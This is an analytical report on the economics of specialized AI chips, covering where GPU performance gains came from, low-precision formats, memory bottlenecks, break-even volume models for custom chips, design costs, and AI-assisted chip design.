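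The last step, from the H100 to the B200, gives a better idea of the current rate of improvement. Peak speed rose fivefold, but halving the length of the numbers and doubling the silicon each doubled it. At 8 bits, the H100 does 4,000 trillion operations per second and the B200 does 10,000 trillion, or 2.5 times as many. Because the B200 has two pieces of silicon instead of one, each piece is only about 25% faster for the same number format.

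Transistors account for nearly all the progress in Bitcoin chips but only a factor of 3 in AI chips, partly because the gains are counted differently. Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a lecture in Singapore, explains that the factor of 3 covers only performance per watt. Newer nodes also fit more transistors into the same area, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff would count as a gain from transistors. Dally says the spacing of the wires shrank by a little less than a factor of 3 between the 28- and 4-nanometre nodes. That makes room for up to nine times as many transistors, or eighteen times with two pieces of silicon. Dividing 5,000 by 18 leaves a specialization return of roughly 280. Accounting for faster clocks would lower this, but it would still be far above anything in Fuchs and Wentzlaff's table.

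The more important reason is that the 5,000-fold gain starts from chips built for other purposes. Nvidia designed its 2012 chips for graphics and scientific computing, which need 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, and AI researchers used what was available. The gain therefore includes the switch to hardware built for neural networks, which makes it more like the total gain in Bitcoin mining since the first CPUs than the gain from one Bitcoin ASIC to the next.

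### How four bits can be enough

The shift to shorter numbers required a way to represent weights accurately with few values, as well as cheaper circuits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, while the weights in a network range from very small to fairly large. If the 16 values are spaced evenly over that range, most of them cover the extremes, where there are few weights, and the many weights near zero round to the same few values.

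Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, deals with this in two ways. One is to replace any weight beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself, so the 16 values can sit closer together where most of the weights are. A lower limit distorts the largest weights more but reduces the rounding error in all the others, and the best limit balances the two errors. Dally says that with the best limit, four bits are almost as accurate as six would be without it.

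The other way is to use a separate scale for each small group of numbers. Every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, which stretches or shrinks the 16 values that four bits can represent to fit that group. The scale factor adds half a bit per number, so the format uses four and a half bits per number. Smaller groups would fit better but need more scale factors.

### Memory has fallen behind

A chip's arithmetic speed is useful only if data arrive in time. Nvidia's P100, from 2016, could do about 21 trillion 16-bit operations per second and move 0.73 trillion bytes per second to or from its main memory. The B200 can do 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations and move 8 trillion bytes per second. Arithmetic became more than 900 times as fast, while memory became 11 times as fast. Using 4-bit numbers makes up some of the difference because each byte holds four times as many, but the numbers moved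 per second still increased only 44-fold.

How much a chip gains from faster arithmetic depends on how many times it can use each piece of data it reads from memory. When a language model processes a user's question, it can handle all the words at once and use each weight many times. When it generates the answer, it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must read every weight in the model for each token. With a single user, the chip uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition per token. At 4 bits per weight, the B200's memory can supply about 16 trillion weights per second, enough for 32 trillion operations, which is less than 0.2% of the chip's peak speed.

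Operators serve many users together so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them, but each user then waits longer for an answer. Dally says that systems built with chips of the B200's generation can produce around 250 tokens per second for one user, and that Nvidia hopes to reach 2,500 or 5,000. That will require faster memory and shorter delays in communication between chips, rather than more arithmetic. In this kind of inference (running a trained model), users see far less progress than the thousandfold gains in peak speed suggest.

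### Which gains can happen again

Several of the factors in Dally's list can provide little further gain. In GPUs on sale in 2026, instruction overhead has fallen to about 11% of the energy used. Eliminating it would let a chip do only about 12% more work on the same power, compared with a 12.5-fold gain so far.

Numbers can be shortened below four bits, but the length can be halved only a few more times. The step from 8 bits to 4 doubled the B200's speed. If two further halvings each doubled it again, they would bring another factor of 4 and leave one bit per number. Dally notes that clever coding can go below one bit on average, and hints that future Nvidia chips will use fewer than four. He also says that the move from 32 bits to 16 was "really easy" and that the next steps will be harder. The scale factors take up a larger share of the total as the numbers shrink, and a network with less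 accurate numbers may need to be larger to work equally well.

Skipping zeros can still yield some further gains, since present chips skip only half of the weights and don't yet skip zeros in the data that pass through the network. It took Nvidia's researchers years to make even the present method work, because irregular patterns of zeros disrupt the regularity that makes the hardware efficient. Designers can keep adding silicon for longer, but each addition costs money and uses power, so it does little for performance per dollar.

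Software also brings gains. Six months after Nvidia first entered the H100 in a set of standard speed tests, better software had made the same chip 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Programmers can repeat such gains with each new chip, but only until its actual speed reaches its peak.

Two kinds of gain can recur without an obvious end: those from new process nodes, for as long as manufacturers can develop them, and those from changes in the calculation itself. A new type of neural network gives designers a new problem with new shortcuts, which moves the accelerator wall further away. As an older example of how much an algorithm can matter, Dally cites GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network that beat its rival VGG with about a tenth as many operations. Frequent changes in algorithms are also a reason not to specialize too far. In his lecture, Dally mentions the language model DeepSeek V3, which used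 an unfamiliar method for one of its main steps and would have run badly on a chip with the usual method wired in.

In the lecture, Dally said he still saw "room for a bunch of doublings" in the performance of single chips. In his 2024 slides, he estimated that better number formats, sparsity and data movement could bring a future gain of about a factor of 10, and more efficient and specialized models another factor of 10 to 100. If chips kept doubling in speed every year, they would use up the first factor of 10 in a little over three years.

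A test chip from Nvidia's research group provides some physical evidence for a gain of that size. It did 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 9 for the H100, according to the 2023 slides. However, the test chip worked with 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros, while the H100 figure is for 8 bits. The test chip also ran at its lowest usable voltage and measured only 0.15 square millimetres. A full-sized product would keep only part of that advantage, and the B200 already has the part that comes from 4-bit numbers.

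### Do old process nodes protect specialized chips?

Thompson and Spanuth argued in their 2018 working paper that slower progress in leading-edge manufacturing hurts specialized chips much less than CPUs, because specialized chips often use older, cheaper nodes. They cited estimates from Samsung and a market-research firm that the cost per transistor had begun to rise at newer nodes. They also cited the phone-chip company Qualcomm, which had suggested that the 28-nanometre node, introduced in 2011, might remain the cheapest.

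The first TPU fits this argument. Google started thinking about it in 2013 and made it at 28 nanometres, although smaller transistors were available by the time the company wrote about it. The chip suited its task so much better than a CPU did that it could outperform one without the newest transistors.

A chip on an old node gains when its maker moves to a newer one. The early Bitcoin ASICs used 130- and 110-nanometre transistors, which were many years out of date. Within 15 months the makers had moved from 110 to 28 nanometres, and soon afterwards they reached 16. They gained so much from transistors because they were catching up on nodes that sales of other companies' products had already funded. A chip that starts far behind can keep catching up for a while even if the leading edge stops moving, but once it catches up, its transistors improve only as fast as manufacturing does.

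AI chips have almost no catching up left to do. Nvidia's main AI GPUs have stayed at the newest manufacturing node or close behind it, using 28-nanometre transistors in 2012, 16 in 2016 and 2017, and then 7, 5 and 4, so the argument about old nodes doesn't apply to them. The published version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* assumes that all processors can use the newest node. On that assumption, each new specialized chip improves less on the last when progress in manufacturing slows.

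So far, AI chips have depended on new nodes less than most chips have. New nodes contributed a factor of 3 in 12 years, or about 10% a year, while peak speed doubled every year. This probably understates their contribution, since they also made room for the extra arithmetic units. As the one-time gains run out, new nodes will have to supply a larger share of any further improvement.

Specialized chips may not be able to keep improving at their past rate. *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (Yu and Wentzlaff, 2026) models a set of specialized circuits over the eight nodes after 3 nanometres. It finds that to keep up that rate with present methods, chips would need at least 78 times as much area and would cost at least 117 times as much to make. Stacking layers of silicon would provide some of the area, with liquid cooling to remove the heat. The paper also recommends making specialized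 circuits somewhat more flexible, so that several tasks can share the same silicon.

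## How large a market must be to pay for a specialized chip

The simplest way to find a break-even volume is to divide the design cost by the saving on each unit. Electronic Design's *The Economics of ASICs* gives the example of a single-use wearable device. Off-the-shelf parts would have cost $7.56 per device. A custom chip cost $2.30 per device, plus $5.3 million to design. The custom chip therefore saved $5.26 per device, and the maker had to ship about a million devices to recover the design cost.

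This calculation leaves out time, which matters more for processors than for a throwaway device because new CPUs keep improving while a specialized chip's speed is fixed when it is made.

### The Thompson–Spanuth model

In the working-paper version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth derive a model that includes time. They compare buying one specialized chip with spending the same money on a series of improving CPUs until the money runs out after T years. The better choice is the one that does more total work over those T years.

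Suppose the specialized chip is S times as fast as today's CPU. Measured in years of work by today's CPU, it does S × T. The CPUs start at a speed of 1 and reach e^(rt) after t years, where r is the continuous growth rate:

r = ln(1 + yearly improvement)

Adding up their work over the whole period (the integral of e^(rt) from 0 to T) gives (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ r. The two options do equal work when:

S = (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT)

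The right-hand side is the average speed, over the T years, of the CPUs the buyer would have owned instead of the specialized chip. To break even, the specialized chip must match that speed.

T depends on prices. If a specialized chip costs as much as ten CPUs and the buyer keeps each CPU for m years, the same money buys 10 × m years of CPUs. Thompson and Spanuth assume that both kinds of chip cost κ (kappa) to manufacture. For CPUs, they add another κ per chip for fixed costs, because Intel's fixed and variable costs were about equal. For the specialized chip, they divide its fixed design cost F by the number made, N. They assume that sellers add the same percentage of profit to both, so it cancels out:

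T = m × (κ + F/N) ÷ 2κ = (m/2) × (1 + F/(κN))

They set F at $30 million, a 2018 estimate for a chip on an older process node. They set κ at $50 by dividing Intel's yearly production costs of about $20 billion by the roughly 400 million processors it sold. They set m at 4 years, which is how long people used to keep a PC, according to Intel's chief executive.

For example, take a specialized chip that is 10 times as fast as a CPU, when CPUs improve 8% a year. Then r is ln(1.08), or 0.077. The break-even formula has no neat solution for T, but trial and error shows that it equals 10 when rT is about 3.615. Dividing by 0.077 gives a T of 47 years. Rearranging the formula for T gives the number of chips:

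N = (F/κ) ÷ (2T/m − 1) = 600,000 ÷ 22.5 ≈ 27,000

At that volume, each specialized chip costs about $1,170, of which about $1,120 is design cost. The same money buys nearly 12 CPUs at $100 each, which would last about 47 years if used one after another for four years each.

The table shows the volumes that Thompson and Spanuth report, with the value of T that each implies.

| Speed-up | Chips needed if CPUs improve 48% a year | T | Chips needed if CPUs improve 8% a year | T |
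|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × | 83,000 | 17 years | 15,000 | 84 years |
| 10 × | 167,000 | 9 years | 27,000 | 47 years |
| 2 × | 1,000,000 | 3 years | 81,000 | 16 years |

Solving the paper's formula again gives 166,000 instead of 167,000 and 84,000 instead of 81,000, which doesn't affect the argument. The paper's figures for CPU progress are 48% in 2000–04 and 8% in 2008–13. A task that needed 83,000 chips could justify a specialized design in the earlier period only if it ran 100 times as fast, whereas running twice as fast was enough in the later period.

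The working paper treats 10 times as a realistic speed-up, based on the range of programs that Google ran on its first TPU. It also cites Intel researchers who disputed the very large speed-ups reported for GPUs and found an advantage of only about 2.5 times after carefully optimizing the CPU software. With a speed-up of 2.5 times, the formula gives about 564,000 chips at the old rate of CPU progress and 63,000 at the new one.

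N is the number of chips made from one design, for all buyers, over the design's useful life. A thousand small users may together need enough chips, but they have to find each other and agree on a design. Cloud companies can solve this by paying for the chip themselves and renting it out. If a task's algorithm changes often, N can be small even when the task has many users, because each design sells for only a short time.

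### The cost of rewriting software

Most software written for CPUs can't run on a specialized chip, so someone has to rewrite it. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that this costs $11 per line of code. They assume that a programmer costs $97,500 a year including taxes and benefits, works 1,780 hours and writes five lines an hour.

At that price, rewriting a program of 100,000 lines costs about $1.1 million, which raises the total fixed cost, and therefore the break-even volume, by less than 4%. Rewriting Microsoft Office, which has about 45 million lines, would cost about $500 million, if it could run on such a chip at all. The fixed cost would rise from $30 million to $530 million. With a tenfold speed-up and CPUs improving 8% a year, the break-even volume would rise from 27,000 chips to about 470,000.

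The estimate for a large program is probably too high in two ways. It charges the entire rewrite to a single generation of chips, although later generations can often run the same code. It also covers the whole program, although few buyers would need to move more than the slow, repetitive parts to the new chip. But each line may cost more than $11, because programming a specialized chip often takes rarer skills.

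The cost of rewriting software also discourages companies from switching back to CPUs. Once a company has moved its software to a specialized chip, a new CPU must be enough of an improvement to justify the cost of a second rewrite. Thompson and Spanuth therefore expect that many users who leave CPUs would not return even if CPU progress recovered.

### How long the chips would have to last

In the model, the buyer keeps using the same specialized chip for all T years, which is 84 years with a 100-fold speed-up and slow CPU progress. Even the 47 years in the worked example is far longer than people normally use a processor.

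A more realistic method gives the specialized chip a fixed life of, say, five years and compares how much work each option does per dollar in that time. With the same costs as before, the CPU buyer spends $100 every four years, or $125 over five years. If CPUs improve 8% a year, that $125 buys as much work as today's CPU does in 6.1 years, at about $20.50 per year of work. A specialized chip that is 10 times as fast does 50 years' worth of work, which would cost $1,025 on CPUs. Each chip costs $50 to make, which leaves $975 to pay for the design. The design costs $30 million, so the break-even volume is about 31,000 chips.

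If CPUs improve 48% a year, the same $125 buys 15.6 years of work. The specialized chip's work then costs only $402 on CPUs, and the break-even volume is about 85,000.

The slowdown in CPUs therefore cuts the threshold from 85,000 to 31,000, a factor of 2.8, while the original formula gives a factor of 6.2. The original formula exaggerates the effect because it compounds CPU progress over decades. It also overstates how hard specialized chips were to justify in the fast period, because it compares a nine-year-old specialized chip with CPUs that have improved more than thirtyfold.

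Some specialized chips are replaced after much less than five years. Xie, Davidson and colleagues (2018), in *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing*, assumed a life of 18 months for ASICs and three years for CPUs and GPUs. With those lifetimes and a tenfold speed-up, the break-even volume is about 95,000 chips when CPUs improve quickly and 71,000 when they improve slowly. The slowdown makes less difference over such a short life because CPUs can't gain much in 18 months at either rate. It is therefore a weak explanation for why a field that replaces its specialized chips this often started using them.

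### Other assumptions

The published version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* gives the same volumes. They are based on a fixed cost of $30 million, the estimate for an older node. But in the published model every chip can use the newest node, where the article estimates that a specialized chip costs $80 million. The break-even volume is proportional to the fixed cost, so using $80 million raises the 27,000 chips in the example to about 71,000.

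The published article also reports that people had begun to keep their PCs for five or six years instead of four. This makes CPUs cheaper per year of use and specialized chips harder to justify. If CPUs are replaced every five to six years, the threshold in the example is 34,000 to 41,000 chips. Slower CPU improvement therefore lowers the threshold by making a specialized chip's lead last longer, but raises it by letting people spend less on CPUs.

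Another simplification, with a smaller effect, is that the formula treats the buyer's CPU as getting faster every day, although the buyer only pays for a new one every four years. Thompson and Spanuth defend this by arguing that large users are always replacing some of their machines. If a buyer instead replaces all its machines at once every four years, the threshold for a tenfold speed-up falls from 166,000 to 119,000 chips with fast CPU progress, and from 27,000 to 25,000 with slow progress.

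### How much the rate of CPU progress matters

The model depends on how fast CPUs improve per dollar, and economists disagree about that rate. Thompson and Spanuth also treated falls in price as if they were equal rises in performance per dollar. The table shows the break-even volume for a tenfold speed-up under different estimates of the rate, both with their formula and with a five-year life.

| Estimate of CPU progress | Yearly improvement | Chips needed, their formula | Chips needed, five-year life |
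|---|---|---|---|
| Official index, 2000–04, as they read it | 48% | 166,000 | 85,000 |
| Official index, 2000–04, converted correctly | 92% | 340,000 | 269,000 |
| Official index, 2008–13, converted correctly | 9% | 29,000 | 31,000 |
| Byrne and colleagues, 2009–13, read as improvement | 42% | 144,000 | 73,000 |
| Byrne and colleagues, 2009–13, converted | 72% | 259,000 | 159,000 |
| Middle of the range for desktop chips, 2009–19 | 12% | 40,000 | 34,000 |

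If Byrne and colleagues are right that prices fell 42% a year, a specialized chip still needed a very large market in 2013. Their index fell just as fast in 2000–04, so on their figures the threshold did not drop between the two periods, and it was higher than the 166,000 that Thompson and Spanuth started from. The choice of years doesn't explain the disagreement, because in an earlier version of their study Byrne and colleagues put the fall at 43% a year for 2008–13, when the official index fell 8%.

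Performance per dollar more likely grew 10% to 15% a year after 2009, compared with 67% to 92% in 2000–04. With a five-year life, those ranges imply that the market needed to pay for a specialized chip fell from between 137,000 and 269,000 chips to between 32,000 and 37,000. This drop, by a factor of roughly four to eight, is close to what Thompson and Spanuth reported for a tenfold speed-up. Their two largest errors nearly cancel out because the unrealistic lifetimes exaggerate the drop and the misread price index understates it.

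### Chips or dollars

In both versions of the calculation, the required volume depends on F and κ only through their ratio, F/κ. A chip that costs $30 million to design and $50 to make has a ratio of 600,000. A much larger chip that costs $500 million to design and $5,000 to make has a ratio of 100,000, so it needs only a sixth of the volume if the general-purpose chips it competes with are equally expensive to make. About 4,400 chips would be enough with a tenfold speed-up and CPUs improving 8% a year, but designing and making them would cost $522 million.

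A threshold of "27,000 chips" therefore applies only to chips with costs similar to those in the example. Most AI chips for data centres cost far more than $50 to make, so the published volumes are of little use for judging them. A more useful measure is how much buyers would otherwise spend on general-purpose chips for the same work. The next table gives both measures, assuming a five-year life and Thompson and Spanuth's original costs. The dollar amounts exclude the seller's profit.

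| Speed-up | Chips needed, CPUs improve 48% | Cost of the same work on CPUs | Chips needed, CPUs improve 8% | Cost of the same work on CPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × | 7,600 | $30.4 million | 2,900 | $30.1 million |
| 10 × | 85,000 | $34.3 million | 31,000 | $31.5 million |
| 2 × | 989,000 | $79.5 million | 194,000 | $39.7 million |

The number of chips varies more than 300-fold across the table, while the amount of money varies less than threefold. Unless the speed-up is small, the market only has to be slightly larger than the $30 million design cost. A very fast chip costs little to manufacture per unit of work, so almost everything buyers save on CPUs can go towards the design.

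Measured this way, the slowdown in CPU improvement lets more tasks reach the threshold for a tenfold speed-up but hardly changes the threshold itself. Five years of the same work costs about 2.6 times as much on CPUs that improve 8% a year as on CPUs that improve 48%. A task that would have cost $13 million on the faster-improving CPUs costs about $33 million on the slower-improving ones, which is enough to pay for a specialized chip.

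### The two-for-two rule

Companies that run data centres often know what a computation costs them each year, so they can apply a dollar threshold directly. Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Moonwalk*, describe a rule that some of them had proposed the year before with Ikuo Magaki. They call it the two-for-two rule. According to this rule, a company at least breaks even on a specialized chip if two conditions hold:

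- The computation costs more than twice as much as the chip's design.
- The new chip cuts the cost of each unit of computation at least by half.

Cost here means total cost of ownership, which includes hardware, electricity, cooling and the building. Xie and colleagues specify that the first condition refers to cost per year.

Suppose a company spends A a year on a computation, and a new chip would divide that cost by g, not counting the cost of designing the chip. The company then saves A × (1 − 1/g) a year. If A is twice the design cost and g is 2, theechip's savings equal its design cost after one year. Khazraee and colleagues give the example of YouTube spending $30 million a year on converting videos between formats and $10 million on designing a chip to do it. If the chip halves the yearly cost, it saves $15 million a year and repays its design cost in eight months.

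The two conditions can also trade off against each other. To repay the design within a year, the new chip must satisfy:

g ≥ 1 ÷ (1 − F/A)

To recover its design cost within a year, a specialized chip must make the computation 1.11 times cheaper if the computation costs ten times as much per year as the design, and 11 times cheaper if it costs 1.1 times as much. If the design costs more than a year of the computation it replaces, no chip can recover that cost within a year.

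This is why Khazraee and colleagues regard design cost, rather than the chip's speed, as the main obstacle. In their survey of academic designs, most chips cleared the twofold bar by several orders of magnitude. Making such a chip even faster saves little more money, because a tenfold cut in costs already saves 90% of the bill and a hundredfold cut saves 99%.

The rule is stricter than the Thompson–Spanuth model, which counts savings over the chip's whole life toward the design cost. If a chip halves the cost of a steady computation and lasts five years, it breaks even when the original yearly bill is 0.4 times the design cost. The rule requires a bill five times as large, or twice the design cost. With the 18-month life that Xie and colleagues assume, the break-even bill rises to 1.33 times the design cost, so the rule leaves much less room for error.

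A large cost advantage helps protect a company's investment in a specialized chip, because existing hardware improves while the company designs it. Google took 15 months to develop the first TPU, according to *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*. Suppose a chip costs $10 million to design and would cut the annual cost of a computation from $20 million on GPUs to $10 million. If GPUs deliver 1.4 times as much work per dollar by the time the chip is ready, the GPU bill falls to $14.3 million. The chip then saves only $4.3 million a year and takes 2.3 years to repay its design cost. A chip that cut the annual cost to $2 million would still repay the same design cost in under a year.

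A larger market can also justify a more expensive manufacturing process. Xie and colleagues report that the 16-nanometre node, the newest they compared, gave the lowest total cost for mining the cryptocurrency Litecoin only if the computation would cost at least $805 million on existing hardware. The geometric mean of this threshold across four applications was $6.36 billion. Many markets large enough for a specialized chip were therefore far too small for one on the newest node.

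### Serving language models

*Chiplet Cloud* (2023) applies the same reasoning to a proposed system that would run large language models on many small chips, each with its own memory, instead of a few very large ones. The researchers estimate that designing the system, including its servers, would cost $35 million. Running ChatGPT on GPUs cost an estimated $255 million a year, so they conclude that the new system would need to be only 1.14 times as cost-effective to justify the design. The formula above gives 1.16. Even if the design cost $100 million, the system would need to be only about 1.65 times as cost-effective to repay it in a year.

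They project much larger gains, with a cost per token 106 times lower than on Nvidia's A100 GPU and 20 times lower than on Google's fourth-generation TPU. These figures come from a model of the system's cost and performance, and they use cloud rental prices for the GPUs and TPUs. The researchers calculate that owning the same chips instead of renting them would reduce the cost by a factor of 12.7 for the GPUs and 12.4 for the TPUs. They add that the true savings from ownership would be smaller, because their model leaves out liquid cooling and advanced packaging.

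After dividing out those factors, the new design itself accounts for a gain of about 8 times over the GPU and 1.6 times over the TPU. The GPU comparison easily passes the two-for-two rule, but the TPU comparison fails the second condition. A 1.6-fold improvement on a yearly bill of $255 million would save about $96 million, which would repay a $35 million design but not quite a $100 million one. A company that can already get AI chips at close to cost has much less to gain from designing another than one that rents them at retail prices.

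This also limits how far the large gains in earlier studies apply today. Xie and colleagues calculated that a neural-network ASIC would be 199 times as cost-effective as a GPU, but they compared it with Nvidia's K20X, a 2012 GPU that wasn't designed for AI. A new AI chip must now compete with chips that already have most of the advantages of specialization.

The size of the market also determines how specialized a chip should be. *Chiplet Cloud* compares chips tuned to each of eight language models with one chip designed to run all eight. The shared chip costs 16% more per token on average, but designing eight chips at $35 million each would cost $245 million more than designing one. If the models cost equal amounts to run, the separate chips would be cheaper overall only if running all eight models on the shared chip cost more than about $1.8 billion over the chips' lifetime.

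## What it costs to design a chip, and what is lowering the cost

The number of chips a company must sell to break even on a design rises in proportion to the fixed design cost. For AI chips alone, estimates of that cost range from about $3 million to about $500 million, depending on the process node, the size of the chip and how much of it is new.

### The parts of the cost

Khazraee and colleagues built a model of design cost from late-2016 prices. It covers labour, software tools, licensed circuit blocks, masks and packaging.

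Most of the labour falls into two stages. Front-end engineers describe the circuit in code and test it in simulation, and back-end engineers then turn the code into a physical layout of transistors and wires. A few more people design the circuit board and write the software that sends work to the chip. Labour in the model includes testing the design.

The tools for back-end work cost $20,000 per engineer per month, more than the engineer's pay and benefits, which total about $13,000. Licensed blocks are ready-made designs for standard functions, such as reading from memory. The most expensive ones handle fast electrical signals entering and leaving the chip, and a licence for one costs over $700,000 at 16 nanometres.

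The model's inputs give the following costs for a neural-network chip:

| Part | 40 nm | 16 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | $0.81 million | $1.02 million |
| Software tools | $0.41 million | $0.72 million |
| Licensed blocks | $0.65 million | $1.05 million |
| Masks | $1.25 million | $5.70 million |
| Package and circuit board | $0.14 million | $0.14 million |
| Total | $3.3 million | $8.6 million |

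Masks account for most of the difference in cost between nodes. A set of masks cost only $65,000 at 250 nanometres. Front-end labour hardly depends on the node, but back-end labour per circuit element doubles at 16 nanometres, where the manufacturer has to print the finest layers in two passes.

The labour figures are very low, at about four and a half years of one person's work for the 40-nanometre chip. The researchers estimated the front-end labour from an academic paper and their own experience. The chip consists mostly of copies of one unit, which the back-end engineers lay out only once. A commercial chip with many different parts takes far more work.

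### Why an older node can be cheaper

A newer node makes each calculation cheaper but the design more expensive. Which effect is larger depends on how much work the chip will do:

total cost = design cost + cost of the same work on GPUs × relative running cost

Running cost here includes buying the hardware, powering it and housing it. For the neural-network chip, Khazraee and colleagues put it at 0.57% of the GPU's cost at 40 nanometres, 0.25% at 28 and 0.10% at 16. The formula then gives these totals:

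| Cost of the work on GPUs | 40 nm chip | 28 nm chip | 16 nm chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $3.8 million | $4.6 million | $8.7 million |
| $1 billion | $9.0 million | $6.8 million | $9.6 million |
| $5 billion | $31.8 million | $16.9 million | $13.7 million |

The 40-nanometre chip is the cheapest choice for any workload that would cost between $3 million and $326 million on GPUs, even though it costs over five times as much to run as the 16-nanometre chip. For converting video, a 180-nanometre chip is cheapest between $3.2 million and $160 million. Down to 65 nanometres, newer nodes cut running costs faster than they raised design costs. Beyond that, design costs rose faster than running costs fell, partly because voltages had stopped falling. A cheap design also lets a company replace its chips more often as its software changes.

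However, the GPU in this comparison is again the K20X from 2012. If it had been 100 times as cost-effective, the relative running costs would be 57%, 25% and 10%. The 40-nanometre chip would never be the best choice, and the 16-nanometre chip would be cheapest from about $29 million instead of $2.9 billion. Old nodes therefore suit tasks that still run on badly matched hardware, and mainstream AI is no longer one of them.

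### Estimates for the newest nodes

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* estimates that designing a chip cost $30 million on an older node and $80 million at the leading edge in 2018. Those estimates are several times higher than those of Khazraee and colleagues, who put each of their four 16-nanometre designs at $6 million to $10 million. The most widely quoted figures are higher still, with the consultancy International Business Strategies putting a 5-nanometre design at around $540 million, including software.

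Khazraee and colleagues took their back-end labour costs from an earlier paper by the same consultancy, so the gap comes largely from what each estimate covers. The $540 million total is for a large, complicated chip with much new circuitry and software, which makes it a poor guide to the cost of a simple chip that repeats one unit many times. The $35 million estimate for *Chiplet Cloud*, which would use 7-nanometre chips, comes from the Khazraee model and is probably too low, because that model assumes a small team.

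The usual estimate in 2026 for the cost of designing an advanced AI chip is roughly half a billion dollars. NDTV's *Anthropic Exploring Possibility Of Designing Its Own AI chips*, a Reuters report from April, attributes the figure to industry sources and says the money pays for skilled engineers and for making sure the manufacturing process has no defects. The Standard's *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers* later repeated the figure in the same words, so the two reports provide only one estimate.

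Labour probably makes up a much larger share of the cost of a $500 million design than of the designs in the table. Even at ten times the 16-nanometre price, a set of masks would cost only $57 million. Spending $300 million on engineers at $300,000 a year each would pay for 1,000 engineer-years of work.

Chip buyers have said more about their plans than about design costs. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would design the accelerators for 10 gigawatts of computing equipment to be installed by the end of 2029. If each accelerator and its share of the other equipment drew 2 kilowatts, OpenAI would need five million accelerators, and a $500 million design would add $100 to the cost of each. Designing several generations of chip would raise this to a few hundred dollars, which is still a minor expense for a buyer of that size.

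### Sharing the cost of a design

Smaller buyers need a way to share the cost. Ceze, Hill and Wenisch (2016) observed in *Arch2030* that specialized chips had succeeded commercially only in enormous markets, such as video games and video playback on phones. They wanted designing hardware to become as cheap and quick as writing software, with designers assembling chips from reusable parts.

Many customers share the cost of designing each licensed block. A company can also reuse its own designs. Khazraee and colleagues took designs optimized for one node and moved them to the next, changing little besides the voltage and the circuit board. For three of their four applications, each unit of work cost only 5% to 8% more than with a design optimized for the new node. Skipping many nodes adds more to the cost. A 250-nanometre Bitcoin design moved to 16 nanometres cost 3.7 times as much per unit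 of work as a new 16-nanometre design. Reuse saves front-end labour, but the company still has to pay for a new layout and new masks.

Companies can also reuse chiplets, which are small dies (pieces of silicon) that a manufacturer combines, usually in one package. A company can put the same chiplet into small and large products, or redesign one chiplet and keep the rest, which spreads the cost of each set of masks over more sales.

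Small dies are also cheaper to make because a defect ruins less silicon. *Chiplet Cloud* assumes a $10,000 wafer with one defect per 10 square centimetres. About 70 dies of 750 square millimetres fit on the wafer. Under a typical assumption about how defects cluster, roughly half of these dies work, so each good one costs about $280. The same wafer holds about 417 dies of 150 square millimetres, of which 86% work. Five good ones, which have the same total area as one large die, cost about $140. Packaging costs and the time and energy needed to move data between dies offset part of this saving. The *Chiplet Cloud* design avoids expensive packaging by mounting each die separately on a circuit board.

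A design-service firm can use its engineers, tools and tested circuits for one client after another, so a newcomer doesn't have to build a complete chip company. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design of its first chip while Broadcom contributed specific knowledge. Broadcom also helps Google design its TPUs. If such a firm charges for its work through the price of each chip, part of the client's fixed cost becomes a cost per unit.

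Ceze and colleagues point out that a cloud company can change the hardware behind a service without involving its customers, and can divide one machine among many customers who each need only part of it. The company can buy just enough chips for their total demand. This works better than putting a specialized circuit in a phone, where every buyer pays for the circuit, including those who seldom use it.

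### Designing chips with AI

A prominent recent example of AI-assisted chip design is OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño. TSMC makes it on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had gone from initial design to tape-out, when the finished files go to the foundry, in nine months. It said its own models had sped up parts of the design and optimization.

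Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* gives 18 to 24 months as the usual time to develop an advanced chip, which suggests that OpenAI saved at least nine months. But Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months for OpenAI's chip, starting when the company began hiring the team in mid-2024, which would reduce the saving to between two and eight months. Liu, in *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, also dates Broadcom's involvement to 2024. Google's first TPU, a simpler chip, took 15 months without help from language models.

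OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between hardware and software engineers. Techtime reports that the companies have not disclosed which engineering tasks the models helped with. The case shows that a company can design a leading AI chip quickly with AI assistance, but not how much time or labour the AI saved.

AI can reduce the work of writing, checking and laying out a circuit, which also reduces how many months of tool licences engineers need. It doesn't make masks, wafers, packaging or production tests cheaper. In the 16-nanometre example above, halving labour would reduce the design cost by only 6%, and halving tool costs as well would bring the total reduction to 10%. AI could reduce mask costs indirectly by finding mistakes before tape-out, since a mistake found later can force the company to buy new masks.

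### What cheaper labour does to the break-even volume

Suppose a company designs a present-day AI chip that costs $500 million to design and, as a round assumption, $5,000 to make. The chip is twice as fast as competing chips and lasts five years. Competing chips cost $10,000 each, their buyers replace them every four years, and their performance per dollar improves 40% a year. In the five-year version of the break-even calculation, leaving out electricity, the new chip's work is worth about $9,600, which is what the same work would cost on competing chips. After the $5,000 manufacturing cost, about $4,600 per chip is left to pay for the design, so the company must make about 109,000 chips to break even.

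The effect of halving labour depends on labour's share of the design cost. The table uses shares of 12%, as in the 16-nanometre example, and 60%, which is a guess for a project of this size.

| Case | Design cost | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $500 million | 109,000 |
| Half the labour, if labour is 12% of the cost | $470 million | 102,000 |
| Half the labour, if labour is 60% of the cost | $350 million | 76,000 |
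| Starting case, but nine months late | $500 million | 203,000 |

Halving labour costs lowers the threshold by 6% or 30%, but releasing the same chip nine months late would nearly double it, because competing chips would have improved by 29% and reduced the chip's lead from 2 times to 1.55 times. AI assistance could therefore help more by shortening the schedule than by reducing labour costs.

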